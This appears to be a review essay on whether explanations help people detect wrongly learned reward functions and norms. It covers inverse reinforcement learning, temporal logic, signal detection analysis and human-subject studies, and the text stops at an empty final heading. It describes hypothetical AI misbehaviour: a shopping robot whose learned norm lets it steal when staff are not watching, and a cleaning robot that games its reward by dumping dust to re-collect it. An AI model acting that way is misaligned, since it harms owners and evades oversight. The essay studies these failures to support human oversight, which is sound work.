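# Do explanations help people detect mistaken learned objectives and norms? The evidence from human-subject studies

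## What does it mean for a system to have learned the wrong objective or norm?

Many artificial agents infer their goals from people's demonstrations of a task, choices between two behaviours, or corrections, instead of being given goals written by an engineer. A goal inferred this way is a learned objective. A system can also infer norms, which are rules about what it must, may or must not do, such as not leaving a shop with unpaid goods. Either inference can go wrong, and a system that has learned the wrong thing may still behave well for a long time. A common proposal is to have the system explain itself so that people can notice the mistake. Testing whether they do requires some idea of what form a learned objective or norm takes and what would make it wrong.

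### Inferring a reward function

Researchers usually represent a goal formally as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or course of action. The agent tries to make the total as large as possible over time. Reward functions can be hard to write by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving, where a driver weighs considerations such as speed, following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not trust themselves to state these trade-offs as numbers. They proposed inferring the reward function from a driver's demonstrations, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning.

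A common version assumes that the reward is linear:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here s is a situation, each φ measures one feature of it, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, and each weight w sets how much that feature counts. The designer supplies the features, and the learner finds the weights. According to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), the linear form is appealing partly because people can interpret it.

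Abbeel and Ng's algorithm compares policies, or ways of behaving, by how much of each feature they accumulate over time, with later moments counting slightly less. The reward is linear, so a policy's score is the weighted sum of these totals. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores it by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to a pool, and searches for weights under which the demonstrator outscores the whole pool by the widest margin. It repeats these steps until the demonstrator's lead falls below a small tolerance. At that point, some mixture of the policies in the pool has nearly the same feature totals as the demonstrator, so it scores nearly the same under any weights of limited size, including the true ones. Abbeel and Ng note that this guarantees performance close to the demonstrator's,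 but the algorithm may not recover the true reward.

Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour equally well. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, because it makes every policy equally good. This ambiguity is harmless if the system only has to copy the demonstrator in familiar surroundings, but it matters a great deal if someone wants to know what the demonstrator was after. Skalse and Abate (2024) make this distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner also needs a model of how people's conduct reflects their preferences, and Skalse and Abate argue that any such model will be partly false. For instance, most work assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but behavioural research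 suggests that both assumptions are wrong. More data of the same kind will not correct a false assumption.

### Inferring a norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, took up two complaints about learning morals through rewards: human instructors may find a reward function hard to understand and correct, and some moral and social goals depend on the order of events in ways that a reward function may not capture. They proposed learning a formula in temporal logic instead, a formal language for rules about time. It adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if":

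- G p: p holds always, from now on
- F p: p holds eventually
- X p: p holds at the next step
- p U q: p holds until q does

A ban on shoplifting then looks like this, in a simplified version of a formula from Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, whose shopping robot received its rules ready-made:

G ¬(leave ∧ holding ∧ ¬bought)

In words, the robot never leaves while holding an item it has not bought. Norms can conflict, so each one also has a weight and a priority. The robot may trade off norms of equal priority according to their weights, but complying with a lower-priority norm never justifies breaking a higher-priority one.

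Kasenberg and Scheutz infer a formula from behaviour by searching through candidates and scoring each on length and fit, with shorter formulas scoring better. They measure fit by counting how many time steps they would have to delete from a record of behaviour for the formula to hold for the rest, giving later steps less weight. A good formula needs few deletions in the demonstrations and many in random behaviour, which rules out empty formulas such as "always true".

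In published tests, the method sometimes returned the wrong rule. In one toy world, the demonstrator kept trying to reach a good state, with a 1% chance of success on each try. When the method scored formulas by the states that actually occurred, most of 20 runs returned only "always false", a rule that nothing can satisfy, and two returned the right rule, "always good". When it scored them by the demonstrator's actions, all 20 runs returned the right rule. In the other test, a cleaning robot followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The method never returned that rule, and instead returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean".

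Part of the difficulty is that demonstrations mostly show what to do. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that the formula "true", which permits everything, fits any set of good examples. They cite Gold's 1967 result that good examples alone cannot identify formulas of this kind exactly. Their method picks a concise formula that permits the examples and as little else as possible. This preference is sensible, but it comes from the designer, and the demonstrator may not share it.

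### Kinds of error

A learned rule can lack a condition. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) describe a service robot that picks up objects and delivers them. The rule "after every pickup comes a delivery" fits many of the same records as the intended rule, which adds "with no other pickup in between". A record of pickup, pickup, delivery satisfies the first rule but violates the intended one. The method constructs such records and has a person label each as acceptable or not. In the worked example, which used a simulated person, 16 labels and one hint in plain language were enough. Roy and Huang deliberately avoid showing people the formula and asking whether it is right, because they assume, without testing it, that non-experts cannot be expected to judge this. An extra condition does similar damage, because it narrows the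 rule to cases where that condition holds.

A system can also learn the right conditions but balance them wrongly. A linear reward may penalise collisions too lightly relative to its reward for speed. With norms, the system can rank them in the wrong order, and people cannot detect this error from a list of rules that omits the ranking. For example, a robot may have to follow two rules, not to steal and to bring home everything on a shopping list. If it ranks the second rule above the first, it will steal when it runs short of money.

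Another error is to learn a proxy, a feature that correlates with the right one in the training cases but stops doing so later. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a particular risk when a neural network learns directly from raw input such as images, because an irrelevant feature can appear to cause success until conditions change. When a designer picks the features by hand, the problem is instead that some may be missing, since nobody can list in advance everything that may matter to a person, and the learner cannot put weight on a feature it does not have.

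Then there are features that the learner does have but that the demonstrations never exercised. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop sometimes at a safe distance and sometimes not. The robot later keeps the cup beautifully upright and carries it too close to the laptop. In their model the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

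exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(τ))

where each β stands for how much care the teacher gave to that feature. If β is close to zero for the laptop, its weight w drops out of the formula and every value of w fits the data equally well. A teacher who does not care about laptops and a teacher who forgot about the laptop leave the same record.

### Wrong by what standard?

In the cleaning robot example, "the room is always clean" is not the rule that the demonstrator followed, but Kasenberg and Scheutz observe that it leads to identical behaviour in that small world, and they suggest that it may even be the better description. If a learned objective had to match the true one symbol for symbol, this rule would count as an error, and so would many harmless differences in the weights of a reward function.

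*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) offers a more useful standard, based on what a person expects the agent to do. Each expectation is a constraint on how often the agent visits a set of states, with later visits counting for less. For example, a person might expect the agent never to visit states they want it to avoid, and to visit states they want it to reach more than zero times. A reward function is misspecified if, in the environment where the agent operates, at least one of the policies that maximise it violates at least one expectation. A reward of zero everywhere is therefore misspecified in any environment where the agent could violate an expectation, because every policy maximises it.

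Their definition covers rewards that a person wrote and believed to be sufficient. We can naturally extend it to learned rewards and, by analogy, to learned norms. A learned objective or norm is then wrong if acting on it as well as possible can still fail to meet the person's expectations. This includes an overly strict norm that keeps the agent from doing something the person expects it to do.

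The person's beliefs about the environment can also be mistaken. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe an agent with two switches, where one leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and a supervisor who has mixed them up. No reward function will then satisfy the supervisor's expectations both in the real environment and in the one the supervisor imagines. If a system had learned the correct reward, the supervisor might well reject it after inspecting it.

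### An invented example, and its opposite

Consider an invented case. A shopping robot watches people shop and should learn the norm "never leave holding an unbought item". It learns instead "never leave holding an unbought item while staff are watching":

- intended: G ¬(leave ∧ holding ∧ ¬bought)
- learned: G ¬(leave ∧ holding ∧ ¬bought ∧ watched)

Every shopper in the demonstrations pays for everything, so every demonstration fits both rules. More demonstrations like these would not help, because any behaviour that satisfies the intended rule also satisfies the learned one. A bad example would help, such as someone walking out of an unattended shop with unpaid goods, which a person marks as wrong. A learner that ranks shorter formulas higher would choose the intended rule here. But if the shop's cameras log "seen leaving with unpaid goods" as a single event, and the learner has a term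 for that event, the mistaken rule is shorter.

Suppose the robot also has a lower-priority duty to bring home everything on its owner's list. While there are staff at the till, it pays, as it would under the intended norm, so its owner could watch a hundred trips without seeing any sign of the error. One evening the till is unattended and the robot doesn't have enough money for everything on the list. The intended norm would require it to leave an item behind, but under the learned norm it takes the item without paying. The learned norm is wrong in this shop by the expectation standard. It would count as correct in a shop where staff never look away, which is a reason to specify where a system will operate before approving what it has learned.

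Someone reading the rule could discover all this before the till is left unattended, because the rule includes the words "while staff are watching". But a reader might take those words for a harmless detail, and a summary might omit them for brevity. Experiments can measure how often readers recognize that such a clause is a problem, but they have to distinguish this from a general readiness to object.

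Some errors, by contrast, are easier to see in a system's behaviour than in its objective. Bobu and colleagues recall the stock example of a robot rewarded for the amount of dust it collects off the floor. The policy that maximises this reward dumps the dust back on the floor to sweep it up again. A designer wrote this reward by hand, but a system could learn the same one if its only feature were the amount of dust collected. Nothing in the wording of the objective looks wrong, so a reader would have to work out what an agent could do to increase the reward, whereas anyone who watched the robot for a few minutes would see the mistake.

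What an explanation exposes therefore depends on which part of the system it puts in front of people. The studies with human participants use five main kinds:

- A rule summary is a short list of rules offered as a description of how the system decides, such as the shopping robot's norms in plain English.
- A reward description tells people which features the reward function counts and how heavily, in numbers, words or a chart.
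- A policy summary is a selection of the agent's behaviour, often short clips, chosen to show how it acts in general.
- A plan explanation gives the reasons for a particular sequence of actions, often contrastively, by comparing it with an alternative that the person names.
- A justification defends a decision by citing the norms that it serves or the worse violations that it avoids, as when a robot answers that it left the watch behind because taking it would have been theft.

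## How can a study tell better detection from readier agreement?

Suppose researchers show people the shopping robot's mistaken norm, with its clause about staff watching, and ask whether the norm is right. Someone who says no may have spotted the problem, or may distrust any rule a robot has learned. Someone who approves of every rule will miss this error but judge all the correct norms accurately. Researchers therefore need to show people both mistaken and correct norms and compare how often they reject each kind.

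Researchers also need to know which norms are mistaken. The simplest way is to write the intended norm and then plant an error in it, such as an extra condition. This is harder when people disagree about the standard. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that anyone studying how well people detect unfair outputs first has to choose a standard of fairness. Similarly, a participant might reject the norm "never leave holding an unbought item" because the robot should be free to run out after a lost child, and it would be odd to count this as failing to recognise a correct norm. Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by telling participants what the robot's owner wants and asking whether the norm achieves it.

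People catch some errors unaided, so a comparison group has to judge the same cases without explanations. In a test of justifications, this group could see only the robot's decisions, and in a test of rule summaries, it could watch the robot's behaviour. Researchers need to record whether people in both groups judge correctly, not only whether they like or trust what they see.

### A worked example

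In a hypothetical study, people judge 50 correct and 50 mistaken norms. Without explanations, they accept 40 correct norms and 25 mistaken ones. With explanations, they accept 46 correct norms and 36 mistaken ones.

| Measure | Definition | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | share of mistaken norms that people reject | 50% | 28% |
| False alarm rate | share of correct norms that people reject | 20% | 8% |
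| Sensitivity (d′) | z(detection) − z(false alarm) | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Criterion (c) | −½ [z(detection) + z(false alarm)] | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| False trust rate | share of accepted norms that are mistaken | 38% | 44% |
| Accuracy | share of all judgments that are right | 65% | 60% |

The formulas for d′ and c come from signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgments made from uncertain evidence. Applied to norms, the theory assumes that each norm gives a reader some impression that something is wrong. This impression is stronger on average for mistaken norms, but it varies, so some correct norms look worse than some mistaken ones. A reader rejects a norm when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the averages,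 and a positive value means that people are reluctant to reject norms. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) notes that these versions of the formulas assume that impressions vary equally for correct and mistaken norms.

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.50) is 0, and a fifth of it lies below −0.84, so z(0.20) is −0.84. The two values of d′ are then:

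- without explanations: z(0.50) − z(0.20) = 0 + 0.842 = 0.842
- with explanations: z(0.28) − z(0.08) = −0.583 + 1.405 = 0.822

The explanations barely changed how well people could tell mistaken norms from correct ones, but made them readier to accept both, an acceptance bias. If the researchers had tested only correct norms, they would have seen acceptance rise from 80% to 92% and called the explanations a success. They might instead have concluded that the explanations confused people if they had tested only mistaken norms, because detection fell by almost half. Telling people to accept every norm unless they were sure it was wrong would probably have produced much the same results.

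In a real study, a difference of 0.02 in d′ would not show that sensitivity had stayed the same. With 100 independent judgments in each condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4, so the study could easily miss a moderate improvement. When each person judges only a few cases, someone may also reject every mistaken norm, which makes z(1) infinite and d′ undefined. Researchers usually adjust the count by half a case, treating 25 rejections out of 25 as 24.5.

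Low sensitivity can also have causes unrelated to an explanation's content. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task and lists reasons people miss relevant cues, including poorly designed interfaces, too little time and lack of training.

Studies define hits and false alarms differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" means accepting correct advice and a "false alarm" means accepting incorrect advice, whereas here a false alarm means rejecting a correct norm. Defining them by acceptance instead of rejection leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a reader has to check the definitions before comparing values of c across studies.

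Overreliance means following a system's output when it is wrong. If accepting a mistaken norm counts as following it, overreliance in the example is 100% minus the detection rate, and it rises from 50% to 72%. Overreliance is harder to measure when people answer a question themselves while seeing the system's answer, because some would have made the same mistake alone. *Beyond AI advice* therefore counts only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the system's. Where people gave no first answer, it compares them with a group that had no AI advice.

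### How common errors are

The false trust rate is useful to someone who has just approved a norm and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, but it depends heavily on how many norms were wrong to begin with. Suppose people accept the same shares of correct and mistaken norms as in the example, but only 100 norms in 1,000 are mistaken. Without explanations, they accept 720 correct norms and 50 mistaken ones, so the false trust rate is 50/770, or about 6.5%. With explanations, they accept 828 and 72, so the rate is 72/900, or 8%. These rates are much lower than the earlier 38% and 44%, although people are no better at judging norms.

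Accuracy now moves in the opposite direction, rising from 77% to about 86%, because most norms are correct and people accept more of them. With the explanations, people accept 22 more mistaken norms and reject 108 fewer correct ones. They do better without the explanations if accepting a mistaken norm is more than about five times as bad as rejecting a correct one, which seems likely for a norm against theft.

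*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses a balanced design for a related reason. If a system is almost always right, people who accept everything are almost always right too, and every kind of explanation seems to work. Each participant saw eight answers from a language model to difficult science and mathematics problems, four right and four wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly lacked the expertise to solve the problems, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. This design is good for comparing explanations, but its false trust rates are not forecasts for a system that errs less often. People may also check more carefully when half the answers are wrong.

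The false trust rate also ignores correct cases that people reject. Someone who accepts one correct norm and rejects 49 other correct ones has a false trust rate of zero. Studies need to report the rate alongside the detection and false alarm rates.

### Shifts in readiness in actual experiments

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind among 290 people solving word puzzles. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, while others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without further help. Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations and signs of uncertainty lowered it by 0.34. Sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the change. Because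 a hit in this experiment meant finding a theme that was present, people had become readier to say "present", which is not quite the same as becoming readier to agree with the AI.

Research on misinformation has the opposite problem, with people becoming readier to reject claims. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn about manipulative techniques by spreading fake news themselves. Early evaluators found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards, and took this as evidence that the game worked. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis that separated discrimination from bias. In all but two cases, the game made people more sceptical of headlines in general without helping them tell true from fake.

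One of the exceptions was a study of 1,002 people in India, but they all saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the later set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues ran a version with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them, they found no significant change in discrimination. A study of explanations can have the same flaw if the errors are more conspicuous in the explained norms than in the unexplained ones.

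Training can produce real gains in sensitivity, and the same analysis will show them. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a session in which analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones. Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36, and the criterion moved by a small amount that was not statistically significant, even though the imbalance might have taught analysts to call everything fake. An explanation that helps people detect mistaken norms should likewise raise d′ with little change in the criterion.

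### Why ratings are not enough

Researchers often ask people whether they understood an explanation, found it helpful or trusted the system more. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether such ratings predict performance. People looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was wrong a quarter of the time. It gave two kinds of explanation, one listing the main ingredients it had recognised and the other showing four photographs of plates it had identified as similar.

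Of the 65 people who saw both ingredient lists and photographs as explanations, 65% said they trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists, and 63% preferred that version. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% with photographs. When it was right, they did about equally well with either. Choosing an explanation by these ratings would therefore have left more of the AI's errors uncorrected. The experiment was small and concerned food, but Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated it.

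Palod and colleagues found a similar mismatch, though a much weaker one. People rated one-sided explanations, which argued only for the model's answer, as helpful 83% of the time, against 57% for the model's raw reasoning. But they judged answers correctly 58% of the time with the one-sided explanations and 60% with the raw reasoning. With about 25 people in each group, the difference in accuracy means little, but the one-sided explanations showed no sign of the large advantage that their ratings would suggest.

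Confidence ratings are more useful when researchers compare them with performance. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If people are well calibrated, about 80% of the judgments they make with 80% confidence are correct. In the worked example, accuracy fell from 65% to 60% when people saw explanations. If average confidence rose from 65% to 75%, people would have gone from well calibrated on average to 15 percentage points overconfident. But good calibration does not imply good detection. Someone who guesses every time and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell mistaken objectives from correct ones.

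### Replacing ratings with tasks

Much of the research on explaining learned behaviour concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers on methods that explain an agent's whole policy, a particular sequence of events or a single action. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this field routinely leaves people out of its evaluations, and that the studies that include them tend to rely on ratings. Gyevnar and Towers propose instead giving people tasks with right answers and including a baseline group that sees no explanation. They illustrate this with a small simulated world in which a soldier protects farmers from skeletons.

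In next-action prediction, people see a situation and an explanation and predict what the agent will do, such as move north or attack. This is easy to score, but people may guess the answer from common sense. It also reveals a wrong objective only when the right one would lead to a different action. For the shopping robot, that means situations where the till is unattended and the robot has too little money.

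Goal prediction comes closer to measuring detection. Researchers train several agents on different reward functions, and people choose an agent's goal from a list, which for the soldier might include protecting the villager, only killing skeletons or dying as soon as possible. Success shows that people can recognise a strange goal in a list, but not that they would have thought of it themselves. A list that included "avoid being seen stealing" would give the shopping robot's owner a large hint. Gyevnar and Towers recommend listing goals that do not overlap, but many mistaken objectives differ from the intended one by a single condition or weight. The task is also unsuitable for testing many rule summaries and reward descriptions, because an explanation that states the goal gives away the answer.

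Two further tasks fill some of the gaps. In the first, participants predict an agent's next sub-goal, such as crossing a bridge. This suits long tasks, but researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal, and a mistaken objective may share most of its sub-goals with the right one. In the second, participants say what change to a situation would make the agent act differently. This could expose the shopping robot's extra condition, because removing the staff changes what the robot does. But if participants choose from a list of changes, the study's designers have to think of including the removal of the staff.

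Buçinca and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about prediction tasks. In a separate experiment, they asked 183 people to predict the AI's decision about each meal instead of making their own. Participants did equally well with both kinds of explanation, and this time they preferred the photographs. The difference in catching errors appeared only when people made the decisions themselves. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it.

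Participants in the prediction tasks never judge whether the agent's goal is the one that people wanted. A study could add this judgment after goal prediction. Researchers would tell participants what the agent should achieve, give half the agents that objective and the other half a slightly different one, and have participants approve or reject each agent. They could then calculate detection and false alarm rates, and distinguish participants who misidentified the goal from those who identified it correctly but saw nothing wrong with it.

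## Can people tell that a written rule is wrong by reading it?

Kasenberg and Scheutz chose temporal logic partly so that people could understand what a system had learned, whereas Roy and Huang doubted that non-experts could judge a formula. Neither team tested its assumption on human readers, which was normal in this field. For *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic and either interpretability, explainability or transparency. In 25 of them, the authors claimed that people can interpret formal specifications, which are precise statements of the conditions an agent's behaviour must satisfy. Three cited social science in support but did not use it in their proposed methods. No one other than the authors tried to interpret the specifications in any of the 25 papers.

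### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test, asking 62 adults to check rules for a blue agent playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, the agent has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red opponents. The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numbers and time windows to operators such as "always" and "eventually". For example, a rule can require the agent to be in a certain column at some point between steps 10 and 20. Participants saw the starting positions and a rule, and decided whether every route that obeys the rule wins the game.

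In an invented example, a rule requires the agent to reach the flag within 15 steps and be home by step 30. If an opponent stands in the way, the agent can obey the rule and still lose by walking into the opponent, so the rule is invalid. Also requiring the agent to stay away from the opponent at all times would make the rule valid. If the rule allowed only two steps to reach a distant flag, it would be invalid because no route could obey it. Participants chose between three answers: valid, invalid because an agent can obey the rule and lose, and invalid because nothing can obey it. This task is close to the expectation standard for learned norms.

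Participants first learned the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. The rules appeared as raw formulas, decision trees, or English text with each statement on its own line and nested parts indented. Most participants were volunteers from the general public, but Siu and colleagues also invited researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to specify and verify systems. They classed 13 of the 62 participants as familiar with formal methods. Participants earned $5 plus about 67 cents for each correct answer, and the highest scorer earned a further $25.

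On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking among the three answers at random would have scored about 33%, but always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half the rules were valid. The standard error of the average is about 2.6 points, so the shortfall from 50% may be due to chance, but participants clearly did not do much better than 50%.

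Participants gave more right answers than wrong ones on valid rules, but more wrong answers than right ones on invalid rules, which permitted a loss. Both differences were large. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was 0.82 for valid rules and −1.12 for invalid ones. Participants were right 45% of the time overall and more than half the time on valid rules, so they must have been right less than about 41% of the time on invalid ones.

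Siu and colleagues conclude that people were biased towards affirming rules, the acceptance bias described earlier. The main evidence is that people did much better on valid rules. Their errors on loss-permitting rules are weak evidence on their own, because with three answer options a random guesser would also get two-thirds of those rules wrong. People who said that nothing could obey a loss-permitting rule were also marked wrong, even though they had rejected a bad rule. The detection rate, as defined earlier, was therefore probably higher than the accuracy on invalid rules, but the size of the difference can't be calculated from the published averages.

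Translating the rules into English or showing them as decision trees made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants still tended to prefer the English text, so ratings again did not match performance. The translation went line by line and kept the structure of the formula. A fluent summary might work better, or it might leave out the condition that mattered. Longer and more deeply nested rules were not significantly harder, although there was a slight trend in that direction. All the rules were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

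Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher, but familiarity accounted for only about 8% of the variation in ranks (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 participants with a background in formal methods were very confident, and about equally so when they were right and when they were wrong. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice (d = 0.12).

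### Stopping at the first good plan

Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning route that obeyed the rule and stopped once they found it. This shortcut gives the right answer for a valid rule, because every route it permits leads to a win, and for a rule that nothing can obey, because the search finds no route. It fails on rules that permit both winning and losing routes, which are the kind of mistake that matters most for safety. The shopping robot's owner might check the norm about watching staff by imagining the robot picking up milk, queueing and paying. The norm permits this trip, so the owner approves the norm, although it also permits theft when the till is unattended.

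This explanation fits the pattern of mistakes, but Siu and colleagues did not observe how people reasoned. Some support comes from an earlier series of surveys in *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), which studied how students and researchers understand linear temporal logic (LTL), the simpler language with the operators G, F, X and U. One formula that participants had to put into plain English meant roughly "whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the one after". Several people wrote that the light blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also obeys the formula. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias, and think people might have avoided the mistake if the survey had also asked for one sequence that obeys the formula and one that breaks it.

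### Misreadings that hide errors

The surveys began after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it. Greenman and colleagues first collected common mistakes from a class of 90 students. They then tested 57 students from a later class, 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. People translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula.

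Writing formulas was the hardest task. Both groups of students got 47% of the formulas wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. Someone checking a learned rule only has to read it. When reading formulas, the two groups of students got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong. These formulas were very short. Two of the common misreadings would hide errors in a learned norm.

One is to supply a missing "always". A formula with no temporal operator applies only to the first moment. Suppose the shopping robot learns its norm without the G at the front:

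¬(leave ∧ holding ∧ ¬bought)

This rule forbids the robot from walking out with unpaid goods only at the instant it starts running. Most people would surely read it as a standing ban. When Greenman and colleagues asked about a formula that lacked an "always", four researchers and four of the 11 students made this mistake. In both groups, people added the missing word most often to that formula. People who misread the norm this way would approve it despite the defect, because they would read it as if it included "always".

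The other concerns "until". In LTL, "p until q" requires q to happen eventually. Half of the 57 students, nine of the other 11 and two researchers thought it allowed for q never happening. Suppose a robot has learned to guard a door until its owner returns. Someone who reads "until" loosely will see nothing wrong. But under the LTL meaning, the robot complies only if the owner returns, so it might leave to fetch her. Translating the rule into English might not reveal the problem, because English speakers use "until" in both senses. Greenman and colleagues noticed that people could translate a formula into English almost word for word without showing whether they had understood it.

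Siu and colleagues reanalysed the part of these surveys in which people compared a formula with a particular sequence of events. People did much better here than in the capture-the-flag experiment, perhaps because they had some training, chose between only two answers and had to consider only one sequence. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case except one, where the sequences broke the formula. Siu and colleagues see this exception as a parallel to the bias they found, but it is weak support because one of the groups had only 11 people, and a difference can easily fail to reach significance in a group that small.

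Older research on Z, a formal language for specifying software, found similar problems. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter and colleagues tested computer scientists trained in Z and found that they often fell back on habits from everyday language. For example, they treated a case as relevant to a rule because it shared words with the rule, even when the rule did not apply. They reasoned more informally when a specification referred to real things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training, and a short course helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Siu and colleagues report that the experiments also found a bias towards affirming specifications.

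In a later study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students taking a course on specification recognised 89% of Z's symbols correctly. They interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time and incomplete operations only 63% of the time. Finding a mistake in a learned norm is more like the last two tasks. The finding about real things also matters for norms, which are full of words such as "bought" and "leave". Common sense about shops might lead readers to assume conditions that the norm lacks, although it might also make them suspicious of a clause about watching staff. Capture the flag used grid coordinates, so common sense had little chance to have either effect.

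### An attempt to train people

No independent group appears to have repeated the capture-the-flag experiment. The closest follow-up comes from the same laboratory and includes Siu as an author. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people check rules better if they have to work through examples. The 55 adult participants received video and written tutorials, followed by practice questions. They then judged each of ten rules as valid or invalid, depending on whether it would always lead an agent to a goal within 30 steps without passing too close to an opponent. The rules were longer than in the earlier experiment, with 43 to 97 symbols, but used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of logical symbols.

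A control group judged whether the rule was valid without having to draw anything. The other participants first had to draw routes on the grid, either three that obeyed the rule and won, to call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost, to call it invalid. For some of these participants, a program checked each route and rejected any that broke the rule. The rest received no feedback on whether their routes obeyed it.

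The control group was right 62% of the time, compared with 66% for people who drew routes without feedback and 67% for those who drew them with feedback. All three groups did better than chance (50%), but the differences between them were not significant, even though drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. Each group had only about 15 people after exclusions, so the experiment could have missed a gain of ten points or more.

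Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% in the earlier experiment, but part of the gap comes from having two possible answers instead of three. If random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, the results are about 30 and 18. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight participants who, by their criteria, had given up, such as those in the control group who spent less than a minute on each question. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to find out what people can do when they try, but it probably raised accuracy above what an unselected group would achieve, and some people whose job is to approve rules will presumably also give up.

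In this experiment, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules, so the acceptance bias did not clearly reappear. The bias may depend on details of the first experiment, or the new procedure may have offset it, since two of the three groups had to draw three routes to approve a rule but only one to reject it. The sample was also small, so a bias could have gone undetected.

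The routes participants drew offer further evidence about why people miss errors. When a rule was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who answered correctly. They understood the rule well enough to follow it, but overlooked the routes that obeyed it and still lost. We would expect this if people stop after finding good plans, but the procedure may also have contributed, because it asked anyone who meant to answer "valid" to draw winning routes. Some participants did look for ways the rule could fail. One described imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught, and checking whether the rule would stop it.

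Without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the rule they were supposed to obey. Some participants may therefore have rejected a bad rule because of a losing route that the rule did not permit. These rejections would be counted as right answers, but the reasons behind them would be little help to someone trying to repair the rule.

Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, since none of the three groups was significantly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. People with more experience in science, technology, engineering or mathematics were more confident, and this relationship was stronger for wrong answers than for right ones.

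### Would better-organised rules help?

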